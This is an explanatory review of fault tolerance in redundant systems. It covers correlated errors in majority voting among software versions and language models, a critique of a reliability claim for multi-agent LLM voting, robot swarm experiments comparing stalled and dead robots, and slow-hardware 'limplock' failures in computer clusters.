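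Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they present as strong evidence for the method. Much of the improvement comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined. Any two sound programs outvote it. Voting did little to correct the shared circle mistake. The 95th percentile was 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three. If a flawless program is grouped with two that contain the mistake, it is outvoted whenever the mistake matters, so adding those two copies raises the number of failures from zero to roughly 400.

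Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when a system must be extremely reliable, even longer testing cannot justify the assumption that its copies fail independently. They also argue that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### Language models that make the same mistake

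Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this in two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covers 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the second, which covers 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often when wrong, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Choosing the most accurate models therefore tends to make their errors less independent.

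Adding models can produce a worse answer than using one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote fell short partly because of these shared errors and partly because it gave weak models as much weight as strong ones. However, using the best model instead would require knowing in advance which one it was.

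Researchers often express shared error as a number of effective votes. If N voters have an average error correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the formula

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Adding more attempts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, which is 3.3 in this case. In the paper's tests on competition mathematics, trying to lower the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, did not help.

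Measured correlations vary widely with the task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten models that judged other models' output, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best single judge. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The highest figure, 0.96, comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which measured the correlation between the errors of three models that predicted stock movements.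 Together the three were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as one model alone, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

Having few effective votes does not by itself make a vote less accurate than a single voter. *Unanimously Bullish* proves that, as correlation rises, the accuracy of a three-member majority falls from its value for independent voters to that of one voter, but no lower. The proof assumes a particular pattern in how difficulty varies between questions, which the paper does not test.

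Under other patterns of difficulty, adding models can lower accuracy. Suppose every model gets the easy half of the questions right, while the other half contain a trap that each model avoids only 40% of the time. One model is right 70% of the time, a majority of three 67.6%, a majority of five 65.9%, and a very large group only 50%, because most of its members get each trap question wrong. This happens even though the models are equally good and their errors are independent once the question is fixed. Extra votes make the more common answer more likely to win, even when it is wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu of the general point that majority voting can systematically lock in wrong answers when models' errors are highly correlated.

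### The Six Sigma Agent

The most ambitious recent claim for voting comes from *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Lyzr. Its system splits a business task into small steps and runs each step several times on different language models. It then groups the answers by meaning and picks the largest group, adding more agents, up to 13, if the vote is close. The paper reports that when each agent has a 5% error rate, voting lowers the rate to 0.11% with five agents and 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents. Manufacturers call the second figure the Six Sigma standard.

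Patel and colleagues treat wrong answers as crash faults because the answers are not deliberate attempts to defeat the vote. They conclude that 2f + 1 agents can withstand f faulty ones, rather than the 3f + 1 needed for Byzantine faults. That number is right for a system with a trusted voter, but their reason is wrong. If the errors were crashes, f + 1 agents would be enough. The group needs 2f + 1 because its faulty members still vote. The number also assumes a reliable voter, but this system's voter combines a program that compares meanings with a language model that makes the final choice, and both can make mistakes.

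The reported error rates also depend on independence. An appendix explains that they follow directly from the binomial formula, which adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which most agents are wrong. They are therefore predictions and not counts of observed errors. (For 13 agents the formula actually gives about 1 error per million. The figure of 3.4 is the threshold that the company wanted to reach.)

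Patel and colleagues did measure how far the errors were correlated. Repeated runs of one model had a correlation of 0.42, which fell to 0.18 when they varied the randomness of the output and to about 0.08 when they used different model families. They also derive a limit for correlated errors:

P ≤ (1 − ρ)P_ind + ρp

Here P is the group's error rate, P_ind is the rate for independent agents, and p is the rate for one agent. The formula describes a group whose members all share one result with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. With the paper's values of ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. That is more than a thousand times the advertised rate of 3.4 per million, and adding agents does not reduce it. To guarantee the advertised rate with 13 agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. The paper's figure of 0.99 for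 the tolerable correlation comes from an algebra error. At that value, the group's error rate cannot fall below 4.95%, which is almost the same as the rate for a single agent.

A more modest version of the argument still holds. With a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of at most 1.1% for three agents, 0.5% for five and 0.4% for 13. Going from one agent to five cuts errors about tenfold, which may well justify the cost, but adding another eight reduces them only slightly more. The gain also depends on the correlation being 0.08 for the task in question, and most of the correlations other researchers have measured are much higher.

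Disagreement can also serve as a warning. About 11% of steps in the company's tests produced a close vote. In one, five agents split three to two over how serious a security report was, which prompted a human review. When all the agents make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to prompt a review, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Patel and colleagues accept that voting cannot correct errors that all the models share, and found that it failed only on tasks that were ambiguous or needed knowledge none of the agents had.

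### Voting among agents that may misbehave

Other researchers design the vote on the assumption that some agents will behave arbitrarily. A faulty agent can report high confidence in a wrong answer, so weighting votes by reported confidence can give it more influence. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a method in which the agent that receives an answer decides how much confidence to place in it, so the sender cannot inflate its own weight. The method builds on older algorithms in which each member discards the most extreme values from its neighbours before averaging the rest, much as taking the median removed the effect of the thermometer stuck at 80.

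In some systems, a leader proposes an answer and the system accepts it if enough agents approve. A faulty leader wastes a round, and several in a row cause long delays. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) replaces the leader with a group of evaluators that score all the answers, and combines their scores in a way that limits the influence of faulty evaluators. This method took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of the number of faulty agents, and it chose correct answers more often than systems that needed approval from half or two thirds of the agents. That comparison is not fully direct, because the researchers assumed that the leader would propose a middling answer, just good enough to get the required votes.

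These methods protect a healthy majority from a limited number of bad members. When most of the agents share a mistake, the few with the right answer look like the outliers. *Minority Sentinel* proposes studying how a debate between agents unfolded, as well as the final count, to decide when to accept the minority's answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with known correct answers to help choose the voting method. They found that errors shared by most judges call for a different method from errors confined to a small group.

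Another way to add redundancy is to have one agent inspect the work of the others, but the inspector needs information of its own. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this on 120 arithmetic problems. Four agents worked in sequence, each seeing only the previous agent's output. When the researchers planted an error in the first agent's work, accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an inspector that could read the original problem than with one that could not. In teams with no planted error, adding an inspector that could not read the problem made no clear difference with two of the four language models and lowered accuracy by 19 and 13 points with the other two.

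## Experiments with robot swarms

With robots, researchers can compare crashed and degraded components directly. They can cut all of a robot's power in one trial and only its motors in another, then time how long the rest of the group takes to recover. Bjerknes and Winfield did this with ten small wheeled robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* and found that a robot with dead motors delayed the group far more than one with no power. Later simulations show that the result depends on the task, and in some, a robot that has shut down does more harm than one that is wearing out.

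### Six faults and five behaviours

Winfield and Nembrini had already analysed the problem theoretically for the radio-linked swarm on which they based their three-state model. Each robot regularly broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. To keep the group together, a robot turns around if it loses contact with a neighbour and few of its remaining neighbours can still reach the lost robot. Robots that can see the beacon turn back more readily than the others, and this difference moves the swarm toward the beacon.

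Winfield and Nembrini listed six faults and asked how each would affect five group behaviours if it occurred in one robot or a small share of the swarm (under 5%).

| Fault | Staying together | Keeping the radio network | Moving to the beacon | Avoiding obstacles | Surrounding the beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | none | none | serious | serious | serious |
| Radio | minor | minor | minor | minor | minor |
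| Avoidance sensors | none | none | none | minor | minor |
| Beacon sensor | none | none | none | none | none |
| Control system | minor | minor | serious | serious | serious |
| Everything | none | none | none | none | none |

Only 6 of the 30 combinations are serious, and in all six a robot stays in place while its radio keeps working. Assuming that a control system failure would have this effect was cautious, because Winfield and Nembrini thought a software failure would more probably leave a robot driving straight ahead and out of the swarm, where it would not obstruct the other robots.

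Total failure has no effect on any of the five behaviours. A broken beacon sensor has no effect either, and a broken radio only sets a robot wandering, so partial failure is not always harmful. The six faults are not equally likely, so the table does not show how often the serious ones would occur. Winfield and Nembrini suspected that the motor drive was the least reliable part of the robot. If so, motor failure, the worst fault for the swarm, would also be a common one.

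If their analysis is right, a test that only switches robots off exposes a swarm to its mildest fault. Two recent studies still test robustness this way, so the failed robots in them cannot mislead their neighbours. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) introduces failures while robots are foraging or passing through a corridor, but treats each failed robot as unavailable. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) compares a few capable robots with many simple ones, and a robot that fails stops moving and contributes nothing from then on.

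### How the robots reach the beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield used e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots, with a newer algorithm that replaces radio with infrared light. Three rules produce the movement.

The robots avoid collisions by turning away from anything too close. They stay together using infrared lights, which flash 80 times a second so that other robots can distinguish them from background light. If a robot has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds, it has probably drifted to the edge of the group, so it turns toward the flashing, which it treats as the centre of the swarm.

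The last rule uses the shadows that robots cast on each other. A robot can detect whether light from the beacon is reaching it, but not the light's direction. Robots at the front are lit and shade those behind them. A lit robot keeps a slightly larger distance from its neighbours, so it turns away from the robots behind it a little sooner. This pushes the front of the group toward the beacon, and attraction pulls the rest along. No robot has information about which way the group is heading, and the effect appears only with at least five robots.

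A robot whose motors have failed but whose electronics still work keeps flashing its signal. Its neighbours count it when they estimate the centre of the swarm, so they keep turning back toward it. Bjerknes and Winfield describe such a robot as an anchor. A robot without power is just as stationary, but it does not flash, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it.

### Trials with ten e-pucks

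Bjerknes and Winfield measured the time from a robot's failure until the last robot in the moving group had escaped it. They ran each case ten times. For comparison, they estimated how long the swarm would take to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down. A "stalled" robot is one whose motors have failed while everything else works.

| Failure | Mean recovery time (seconds) | Standard deviation (seconds) |
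|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no delay from the failure | 328 | 174 |
| One dead robot | 387 | 132 |
| Two dead robots | 453 | 172 |
| One stalled robot | 879 | 417 |
| Two stalled robots | 1,279 | not given |

On average, one dead robot added 59 seconds to the baseline and one stalled robot added 551, about nine times as much. The difference of 492 seconds has a standard error of about 138, so chance probably doesn't explain it, even with only ten runs each. The 59 seconds are well within the variation between runs, so a dead robot may have caused no delay at all.

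With two stalled robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs, whereas two dead robots never stopped it from getting there. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only those six runs and, if so, understates the harm. Even in the successful runs, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the stalled ones, leaving five, the smallest group that can still move toward the beacon.

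The failed runs are weaker evidence than the recovery times. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. If stalled and dead robots were equally harmful, a difference at least as large as six successes in ten runs versus ten in ten would occur about 9% of the time.

Bjerknes and Winfield did not run the full removal comparison, which would have needed trials with eight or nine healthy robots and nothing else in the arena. A swarm with its two stalled robots removed would presumably have reached the beacon every time, because eight robots is well over five and smaller swarms of this kind move faster.

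All of this evidence comes from one algorithm and one swarm size, so it cannot establish how other swarms behave. But as Bjerknes and Winfield point out, a single counterexample is enough to refute the common assumption that swarms are robust by default. They claim their reliability model holds for team work, where the result depends on robots interacting. They distinguish this from parallel work, where any robot could do the job alone and more robots only do it faster.

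### Why a larger swarm may do worse

That model begins with a swarm of N robots that works as long as at least k of them do. If M is the mean time between failures of one robot, the chance that a robot is still working after time t is r = e^(−t/M), and the reliability of the swarm is

R = Σ C(N, i) · r^i · (1 − r)^(N−i), summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. With k = 5, N = 10 and M = 8 hours, reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes, by which time the swarm has travelled some 12 metres. On this formula, adding robots would help.

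But the formula ignores the delay that each failure causes. Bjerknes and Winfield argue that the delay grows with the swarm, for two reasons. Larger swarms move more slowly, with a speed of C/√N, where C is a constant. They are also wider, with a diameter of D√N, where D depends on how closely the robots pack together. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to clear a failed robot, which takes

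t = (D√N / 2) ÷ (C/√N) = (D/2C) · N = S · N

Ten robots took 879 seconds to escape one stalled robot, so S is 87.9 seconds. Forty robots would need 3,516 seconds, or nearly an hour, and more of them may fail during that time. Bjerknes and Winfield set k at 90% of N because ten robots always recovered from one stalled member but not from two. Reliability is then the chance that no more than a tenth of the robots fail during one recovery.

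The table shows the formula's results for M = 8 hours. Bjerknes and Winfield plotted the curve only for stalled robots. The last column keeps the 90% threshold but uses the 387 seconds they measured for one dead robot, so S is 38.7 seconds.

| Robots (N) | Recovery time, stalled robot (seconds) | Reliability, stalled robots | Reliability, dead robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 879 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
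| 20 | 1,758 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 3,516 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 8,790 | below 0.001 | 0.27 |

Swarm reliability collapses once more than 10% of the robots are expected to fail during one recovery. This happens at about 35 robots if failed robots stall and at about 78 if they die. With more reliable robots, the collapse happens at a larger swarm size. Bjerknes and Winfield find that a swarm of 70 robots with 24 hours between failures has a reliability of about 0.9, the same as a swarm of 20 with 8 hours between failures.

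The 90% threshold is too strict for dead robots, since ten e-pucks always recovered from two dead members. With an 80% threshold, the reliability of 40 robots rises from 0.94 to above 0.999. The gap between the two kinds of failure is therefore probably wider than the table shows.

The reliability of 0.51 for a swarm of 40 with stalled robots is much less certain, because every measurement came from swarms of ten. The argument about speed and diameter explains why a larger swarm takes longer to drive past a failed robot, but not why the anchoring delay should grow as well. If only the 328-second baseline grew with the swarm and the extra 551 seconds stayed the same, the reliability of 40 robots would be about 0.90. On the other hand, the model is too optimistic in using the recovery time for one stalled robot when it allows up to four in a swarm of 40.

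The eight-hour figure for the failure rate also comes from other robots, in a two-year record of 13 robots by three other manufacturers. The model assumes that every failure is a stall. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that e-pucks fail more often than this because of a poor battery connector, but a bad connector cuts the power, which is the mild kind of failure. The model gives good reason to think that larger swarms of this type eventually stop working, but its estimate of the size at which they do so could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

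### Flocks that circle stuck robots

Anchoring also appeared in simulations with a different movement rule, and it was worse in larger groups. In *Pausing Makes Perfect*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka simulated small robots modelled on young locusts. Each robot tries to keep a fixed distance from every neighbour it can sense, turning toward those that are too far away and away from those that are too close. The robots have no beacon and only have to settle on a common direction. Shefi and colleagues scored their alignment from 0 for random headings to 1 for perfect alignment, excluding the faulty robots.

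The faulty robots were stuck in place from the start, and the healthy ones could not detect this. Over 25 runs per setting, a swarm of 25 slowly escaped even when a fifth of its robots were stuck, but a single stuck robot affected a swarm of 55. Healthy robots circled the stuck ones without getting away. Every swarm started in the same half-metre square, so the larger ones were also more crowded, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of swarm size from that of crowding.

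In a follow-up study, *Bugs with Features*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025) gave the simulated robots more realistic vision, in which one robot can block another's view. When 8 of the 40 robots were stuck, the swarm failed to form an ordered flock. In fault-free tests of the underlying movement rule, swarms of every size became ordered, and smaller ones did so sooner. The 32 working robots would therefore almost certainly have formed an ordered flock without the eight stuck ones.

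In another version of the experiment, healthy robots knew exactly which neighbours were stuck. A healthy robot steered around a stuck neighbour that was too close and otherwise ignored it, much as an e-puck treats a dead robot. The swarm became ordered again in every case, though less so as the share of stuck robots rose. The stuck robots were as much in the way as before, so most of the earlier harm must have come from healthy robots being attracted to them.

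In those runs the healthy robots also paused now and then, as locusts do, and pausing might have helped by itself. This is unlikely, because in the earlier study robots that paused but did not ignore their stuck neighbours did no better than robots that never paused.

A robot can hold others back without stopping completely. When Shefi and colleagues slowed a fifth of 40 robots to 30% of normal speed, a swarm that identified and avoided the slow ones aligned sooner and more fully than a swarm that treated them as healthy. Ignoring suspected robots also carries risks, because healthy robots that have only paused can look faulty and the swarm may split into groups.

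False information can also spread through a formation in which robots position themselves relative to one another. In a simulation from *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), one robot intermittently reported wrong position data and disturbed the paths of two others. Missing robots caused less trouble in the study's communication tests. With up to 45% of the robots removed, the network always found a backup route, usually only one or two steps longer than the original.

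### Robots that work separately

In a flock, every robot responds to where its neighbours are. Foraging robots mostly work alone, and there the results are different.

The simulated warehouse of Milner and colleagues falls in between, since the robots search separately but have to deliver items in a fixed order. Its figures come from actual simulation runs, but the paper gives one number per condition and reports neither repeated runs nor any measure of spread. This matters most for the fault that left robots unable to deliver, where one faulty robot made no difference but two cut deliveries by more than half. Such a robot does harm only if it picks up the next item due, so the result with one faulty robot may have been luck.

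*Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) studies robots that wear out gradually, for example when dirt builds up on their motors and sensors. Each simulated robot searches a ten-metre-square arena for items and carries them back to a base. The arena is either open or has three corridors, each two metres wide, between the items and the base. The robots either know their own positions or work them out through a chain of neighbours that leads back to the base. A robot that loses its link to the chain stops and waits.

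The table shows the median number of items, over ten runs, that each healthy robot in a swarm of ten collected in 15 minutes as the number of robots with motor faults increased. The faulty robots collected at most one item each.

| Setting | No faults | 20% faulty | 40% faulty | 60% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open arena, positions known | 10 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Open arena, chain of neighbours | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
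| Corridors, positions known | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Corridors, chain of neighbours | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the open arena, robots with failing motors barely affected the rest. In the corridors, healthy robots that knew their positions did slightly better when others failed. Although a stuck robot can block a corridor, O'Keeffe attributes the improvement to robots failing outside the corridors, which left less traffic inside them.

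Performance collapsed only where robots needed both the corridors and the chain. Even there, the faulty robots may not have been worse than missing ones. A swarm of five healthy robots also collected nothing in that setting, which suggests that ten were barely enough. In a swarm of 20, healthy robots collected five items each when there were no faults and four each when 60% of the motors failed.

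Sensor faults did more damage when robots relied on the chain than when positions were known. In the open arena with positions known, a robot with poor sensors still collected more than half as many items as a healthy one. When robots relied on the chain in that arena, a robot with a reduced sensing range could strand all those that depended on it. With 60% of the sensors failing in a swarm of ten, the healthy robots' median fell from 10 items to 5.

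O'Keeffe then compared two ways to deal with a robot that is wearing out. It can drive back to the base for repair or replacement, or it can shut down where it is while a new robot starts from the base. Shutting down is the usual remedy for anchoring, but here the dead robots became obstacles. They also tended to cluster, because working robots spent longer near a dead one while driving around it and so were more likely to fail there. In the corridors, dead robots could stop the foraging altogether.

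When positions were known and the fault detector was the same, swarms whose failing robots drove home collected 64% to 137% more in the open arena, and 65% to 96% more in the corridors, than swarms whose failing robots shut down. The main exception was a swarm of five that relied on the chain in the open arena. It collected 60% less because it had too few robots to spare any for the journey.

Much of the loss came from shutting robots down too early. When O'Keeffe also tested a version in which robots shut down at the best possible moment, the swarms whose robots drove home ranged from 16% worse to 20% better with positions known. Shutdown worked best when a motor or sensor had fallen to between 30% and 60% of its original condition. A worn motor still reaches about 73% of its top speed at 60%, and about 12% at 30%. A robot that can still drive does less harm by continuing to work than by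 stopping where others need to pass.

These results do not contradict the e-puck trials. Foraging robots are not attracted to one another, so a failed robot affects them mainly by getting in their way. The e-pucks were attracted to one another, so a failed robot's signals mattered more than the obstruction it caused. The simulations probably exaggerate the obstruction, though, because many of the robots wear out within minutes, compared with the eight hours that Bjerknes and Winfield assumed, so dead robots accumulate much faster than they would in practice.

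Gradual wear also makes the difference between healthy and faulty robots less clear. Buchanan, Alden and colleagues (2023) point out in *A study of error diversity in robotic swarms for task partitioning* that errors differ from robot to robot in a real swarm, which often makes it hard to say which ones are faulty.

### False readings in a shared estimate

Some swarms have to agree on a measurement, such as the average radiation in a contaminated area. In these swarms, a robot can do harm without obstructing the other robots.

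Robots in a swarm usually reach a shared estimate by repeatedly averaging their own estimates with their neighbours'. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, explain that one robot that never changes its value will eventually bring all the others to that value. Suppose three robots can all hear one another, and two estimate 25 while the third is stuck at 0. If they weight all estimates equally, the two healthy robots move to 16.7 after one round, 11.1 after two and 7.4 after three, and they continue toward 0. If the third robot were dead, they would stay at 25. Adding healthy robots slows the drift but does not prevent it.

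One of the voting methods for language-model agents is based on discarding the most extreme values before averaging. In a robot swarm, this helps only while there are no more faulty robots than values discarded at each end.

A single average over the whole swarm is less fragile, because each robot counts only once. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this with 24 real robots that drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated how much of it was white, which was 25%. Up to nine of the robots always reported 0%. The error of the plain average grew roughly in proportion to their number, as expected. For example, if 15 robots report 25% and nine report 0%, the average is 15.6%.

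Strobel and colleagues then made robots pay a token for each report and rewarded only those whose reports were not outliers. Robots that kept sending false readings ran out of tokens and could no longer take part. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points even with nine faulty robots, in five runs with real robots and 20 in simulation. Results were similar in further simulations where the faulty robots sent random values instead of 0%.

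Their approach does not depend on why a robot sends false readings. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which also uses a blockchain, is designed the same way because other robots often cannot tell a dirty sensor from a deliberate lie, or broken wheels from a refusal to move. It lets faulty robots keep participating and regain their reputation if they recover, so the swarm does not permanently lose a robot whose sensor was only briefly obscured.

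Strobel and colleagues describe false messages as more severe than a robot's complete failure. They ran no trials with dead robots, but nine dead robots would have left the plain average at 25%. Filtering removes most of the difference between faulty and dead robots. The faulty robots still delayed the decision because fewer usable reports arrived in a given time, but nine dead robots would have reduced the number of reports in the same way.

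## Experiments with slow machines in computer clusters

Discarding outliers protected the robots' shared estimate, but it does nothing against a slow computer, which still gives correct answers. A slow computer does harm by making other machines wait. Researchers have measured this by deliberately slowing one machine in a cluster, and in some studies they also crashed or removed one for comparison. One slow machine can cut a cluster's output by more than 99%, even when the same software easily tolerates a crashed machine. But the damage depends heavily on the size of the delay, and a very slow machine sometimes does less harm than a moderately slow one.

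### How one slow network card stops a cluster

Hadoop splits a large data-processing job into tasks and spreads them over a cluster. Each map task processes a piece of the input and stores the results on its own machine's disk. Reduce tasks then fetch those results over the network and combine them. In *Towards Reliable Cloud Systems*, Do (2014) ran a workload from Facebook on a test cluster of 30 machines. With healthy hardware, the cluster finished about 172 jobs an hour. With one slow network card, the rate fell to almost one job an hour after 250 minutes.

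A map task on the slow machine finishes on time because it works mostly from the local disk. The machine still looks healthy, so it keeps receiving work. But the job's reduce tasks must all fetch the map results stored there through the same slow network card, so they all run slowly.

Hadoop defends against slow tasks by starting backup copies on other machines. Luu writes in *Slowlock* that it does this if a task has run for at least a minute and its progress score (from 0 to 1) is more than 0.2 below the average for tasks of its kind. If every reduce task is stuck at 0.1, the average is also 0.1, so none counts as slow. In another job Do tried, only some of the reduce tasks needed the slow machine. Hadoop started backups, but they fetched from the same machine and got stuck too. Hadoop should have rerun the map task elsewhere, but that task had shown no sign of trouble.

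By default, each machine has room for only two map tasks and two reduce tasks. As in the 100-machine cluster that Gunawi and colleagues described, stuck tasks on healthy machines block new jobs, and jobs that start also get stuck if one of their map tasks runs on the slow machine. Eventually stuck tasks fill the whole cluster. Do calls this condition "limplock", meaning that the system runs at the speed of its slowest part and can't switch to healthy parts.

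In *The Case for Limping-Hardware Tolerant Clouds*, Do and Gunawi ran three tests on five machines: a word count in Hadoop, a 512-megabyte write to the file system HDFS, and 100,000 insertions into the database HBase. Crashing one machine made the tests only slightly longer, but slowing one machine's network link made all three take orders of magnitude longer. At the slowest setting, 0.1 megabits per second, the HBase test failed completely.

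The software moved work away from the dead machine but not from the slow one, because its time limits were designed to detect crashes. HDFS sends data in 64-kilobyte packets and switches to another machine only after 60 seconds without a reply. A machine that handles one packet every 59 seconds therefore never triggers a switch, even though it transfers only about one kilobyte a second.

### Five systems with one slow part

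The Hadoop test comes from *Limplock*, a 2013 paper by Do and four colleagues. Besides Hadoop, HDFS and HBase, they tested Cassandra, a database that keeps each item on several machines of equal rank, and ZooKeeper, which stores small records that other systems use to coordinate. Their 56 experiments covered 22 procedures, such as reading, writing and replacing lost data. They slowed one disk or network card by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000, and repeated each experiment three to five times. Fifteen of the 22 procedures could go into limplock.

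| System | Slow part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hadoop | Network card of one machine in 30 | Jobs per hour fell from 172 to almost 1 |
| HDFS | One of the master's three disks | Reads from the master's memory fell by a factor of 233 |
| HDFS | Network card of one storage machine | Replacing lost copies took 309 times as long |
| ZooKeeper | Network card of one follower | Requests per second fell from 90 to 3 |
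| HBase | Network card of one storage machine | Reads from memory became 620 times slower |
| Cassandra | Network card of one machine | Response time almost doubled when not every copy had to answer |

Some of the worst slowdowns affected operations that did not use the slow part. The HDFS master, which keeps track of where all the data is, writes its log to three disks so that it can keep working if one fails. Each update waits for all three disks, with no time limit. The master has only ten threads for handling requests, and when slow log writes occupy all ten, even requests that need only the master's memory have to wait. According to Do, the developers probably relied on the operating system to report an error if a disk failed, but a slow disk produces no error.

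In ZooKeeper, one slow follower can severely reduce throughput, even though the leader sends every update to its followers and needs only a majority to confirm it. The leader keeps a queue of updates that the slow follower has not yet received. This caused no harm in a test of about 30 seconds, but in a longer test the queue used up the leader's memory, and throughput collapsed after 100 seconds. The leader later crashed and the group elected a new one, but throughput recovered to only 13 requests a second. The new leader had to send the slow follower a large copy of everything it had missed, and this transfer kept failing and restarting.

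A slow machine can also weaken a cluster's protection against crashes. When an HDFS machine fails, the others make new copies of the data it held. Each machine can run only two copying threads at a time, and copying to or from a slow machine can tie up both. In one experiment, recovery took 37 hours instead of about seven minutes. If more machines had failed in the meantime, some of the data might have been permanently lost.

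Cassandra coped best. It handles reads and writes in separate thread pools, so stuck writes do not block reads. It also stops holding unanswered requests in memory after ten seconds and records on disk what it still has to send.

Seven of the 22 procedures never stalled. If the slow machine runs a reduce task, the other reduce tasks get ahead of it, so Hadoop detects the difference and starts a backup on another machine. A slow network card in the job tracker, which hands out tasks, does no harm because the tracker moves little data. Slow disks in HDFS storage machines were also harmless, but this may be because the test cluster's network was slow. It carried at most 12.5 megabytes a second, and the disks would have mattered only above about 17, so they could cause problems on a faster network.

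Luu notes that the graphs show slow hardware doing more harm than failed hardware in most but not all of the experiments. A failed disk made some operations faster, because the system had one fewer copy to write.

### Waiting for a hundred servers

Slow machines do more damage when a request needs many of them. Suppose a web page needs answers from 100 servers, and each answer has a 1% chance of being slow, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is

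1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

so 63% of pages load slowly even though 99% of answers are fast. If one particular server of the 100 is always slow and every page needs all 100, then every page is slow. Needing this many servers is realistic. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois describe how one web request at Facebook can involve hundreds of cache servers.

The result depends on the rule for waiting, as the table shows for the same 1% chance.

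| Rule | Slow pages |
|---|---|
| Wait for all 100 answers | 63% |
| Use the first 99 answers | 26% |
| Use the first 97 answers | 1.8% |
| Ask two servers for each item and use the faster answer | 1.0% |

Do uses a similar formula for a cluster of n machines with one slow member. If each of r reads goes to a random machine, the chance that at least one reaches the slow machine is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^r. HDFS writes each block to three machines and waits for all of them, so for writes the chance is 1 − ((n − 3)/n)^r. In a cluster of 30, the chance of reaching the slow machine at least once is 29% for ten reads and 65% for ten writes. The extra copies protect the data against crashes, but here they more than double the chance that a slow machine will delay a request.

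Training a large AI model also uses many processors that wait for one another. *Greyhound* (2025) reports that slow parts in a cluster of more than 10,000 graphics processors made large training jobs take 34% longer on average.

### Smaller delays in newer software

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *One-Size-Fits-None* that the Limplock experiments concentrate on worst cases, such as a disk that is permanently a thousand times too slow. Their testing pipeline, Xinda, also injects much milder faults. It delays one machine's network traffic by 0.1 milliseconds to one second, delays its file system by one millisecond to one second, or drops 1% to 70% of its network packets. They tested Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, the database CockroachDB, the message system Kafka, and etcd, which does a similar job to ZooKeeper. They ran each experiment 50 times, mostly on clusters of three to six machines.

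A network delay of one millisecond on one machine reduced the throughput of Cassandra, HBase and Kafka by more than 25%, and a delay of ten milliseconds could reduce it by 70%. CockroachDB and etcd lost more than 25% only when the delay reached 100 milliseconds. Cassandra did well in the Limplock tests, but the two results do not necessarily conflict. The Limplock tests used an older version and ran at 30% to 70% of full load, whereas Lu and colleagues kept every machine busy.

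The slowdown also depends on the type of work. With a delay of ten milliseconds, etcd lost 85% of its throughput when clients only read data and 15% when they only wrote it. The percentage lost was higher on better hardware. The same delay reduced throughput by 7% with one processor core per machine and by 72% with five, because a request normally took 74 milliseconds with one core and ten with five.

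All six systems try to detect slowness with fixed time limits, which often fail to trigger. HBase switches to different storage machines if one write to its log takes more than ten seconds, or if more than 100 writes in a minute take longer than 100 milliseconds each. When Lu and colleagues delayed one machine's traffic by one second for a minute, HBase lost more than 98% of its throughput. It was making so few writes that it recorded only 32 slow ones, too few to trigger a switch.

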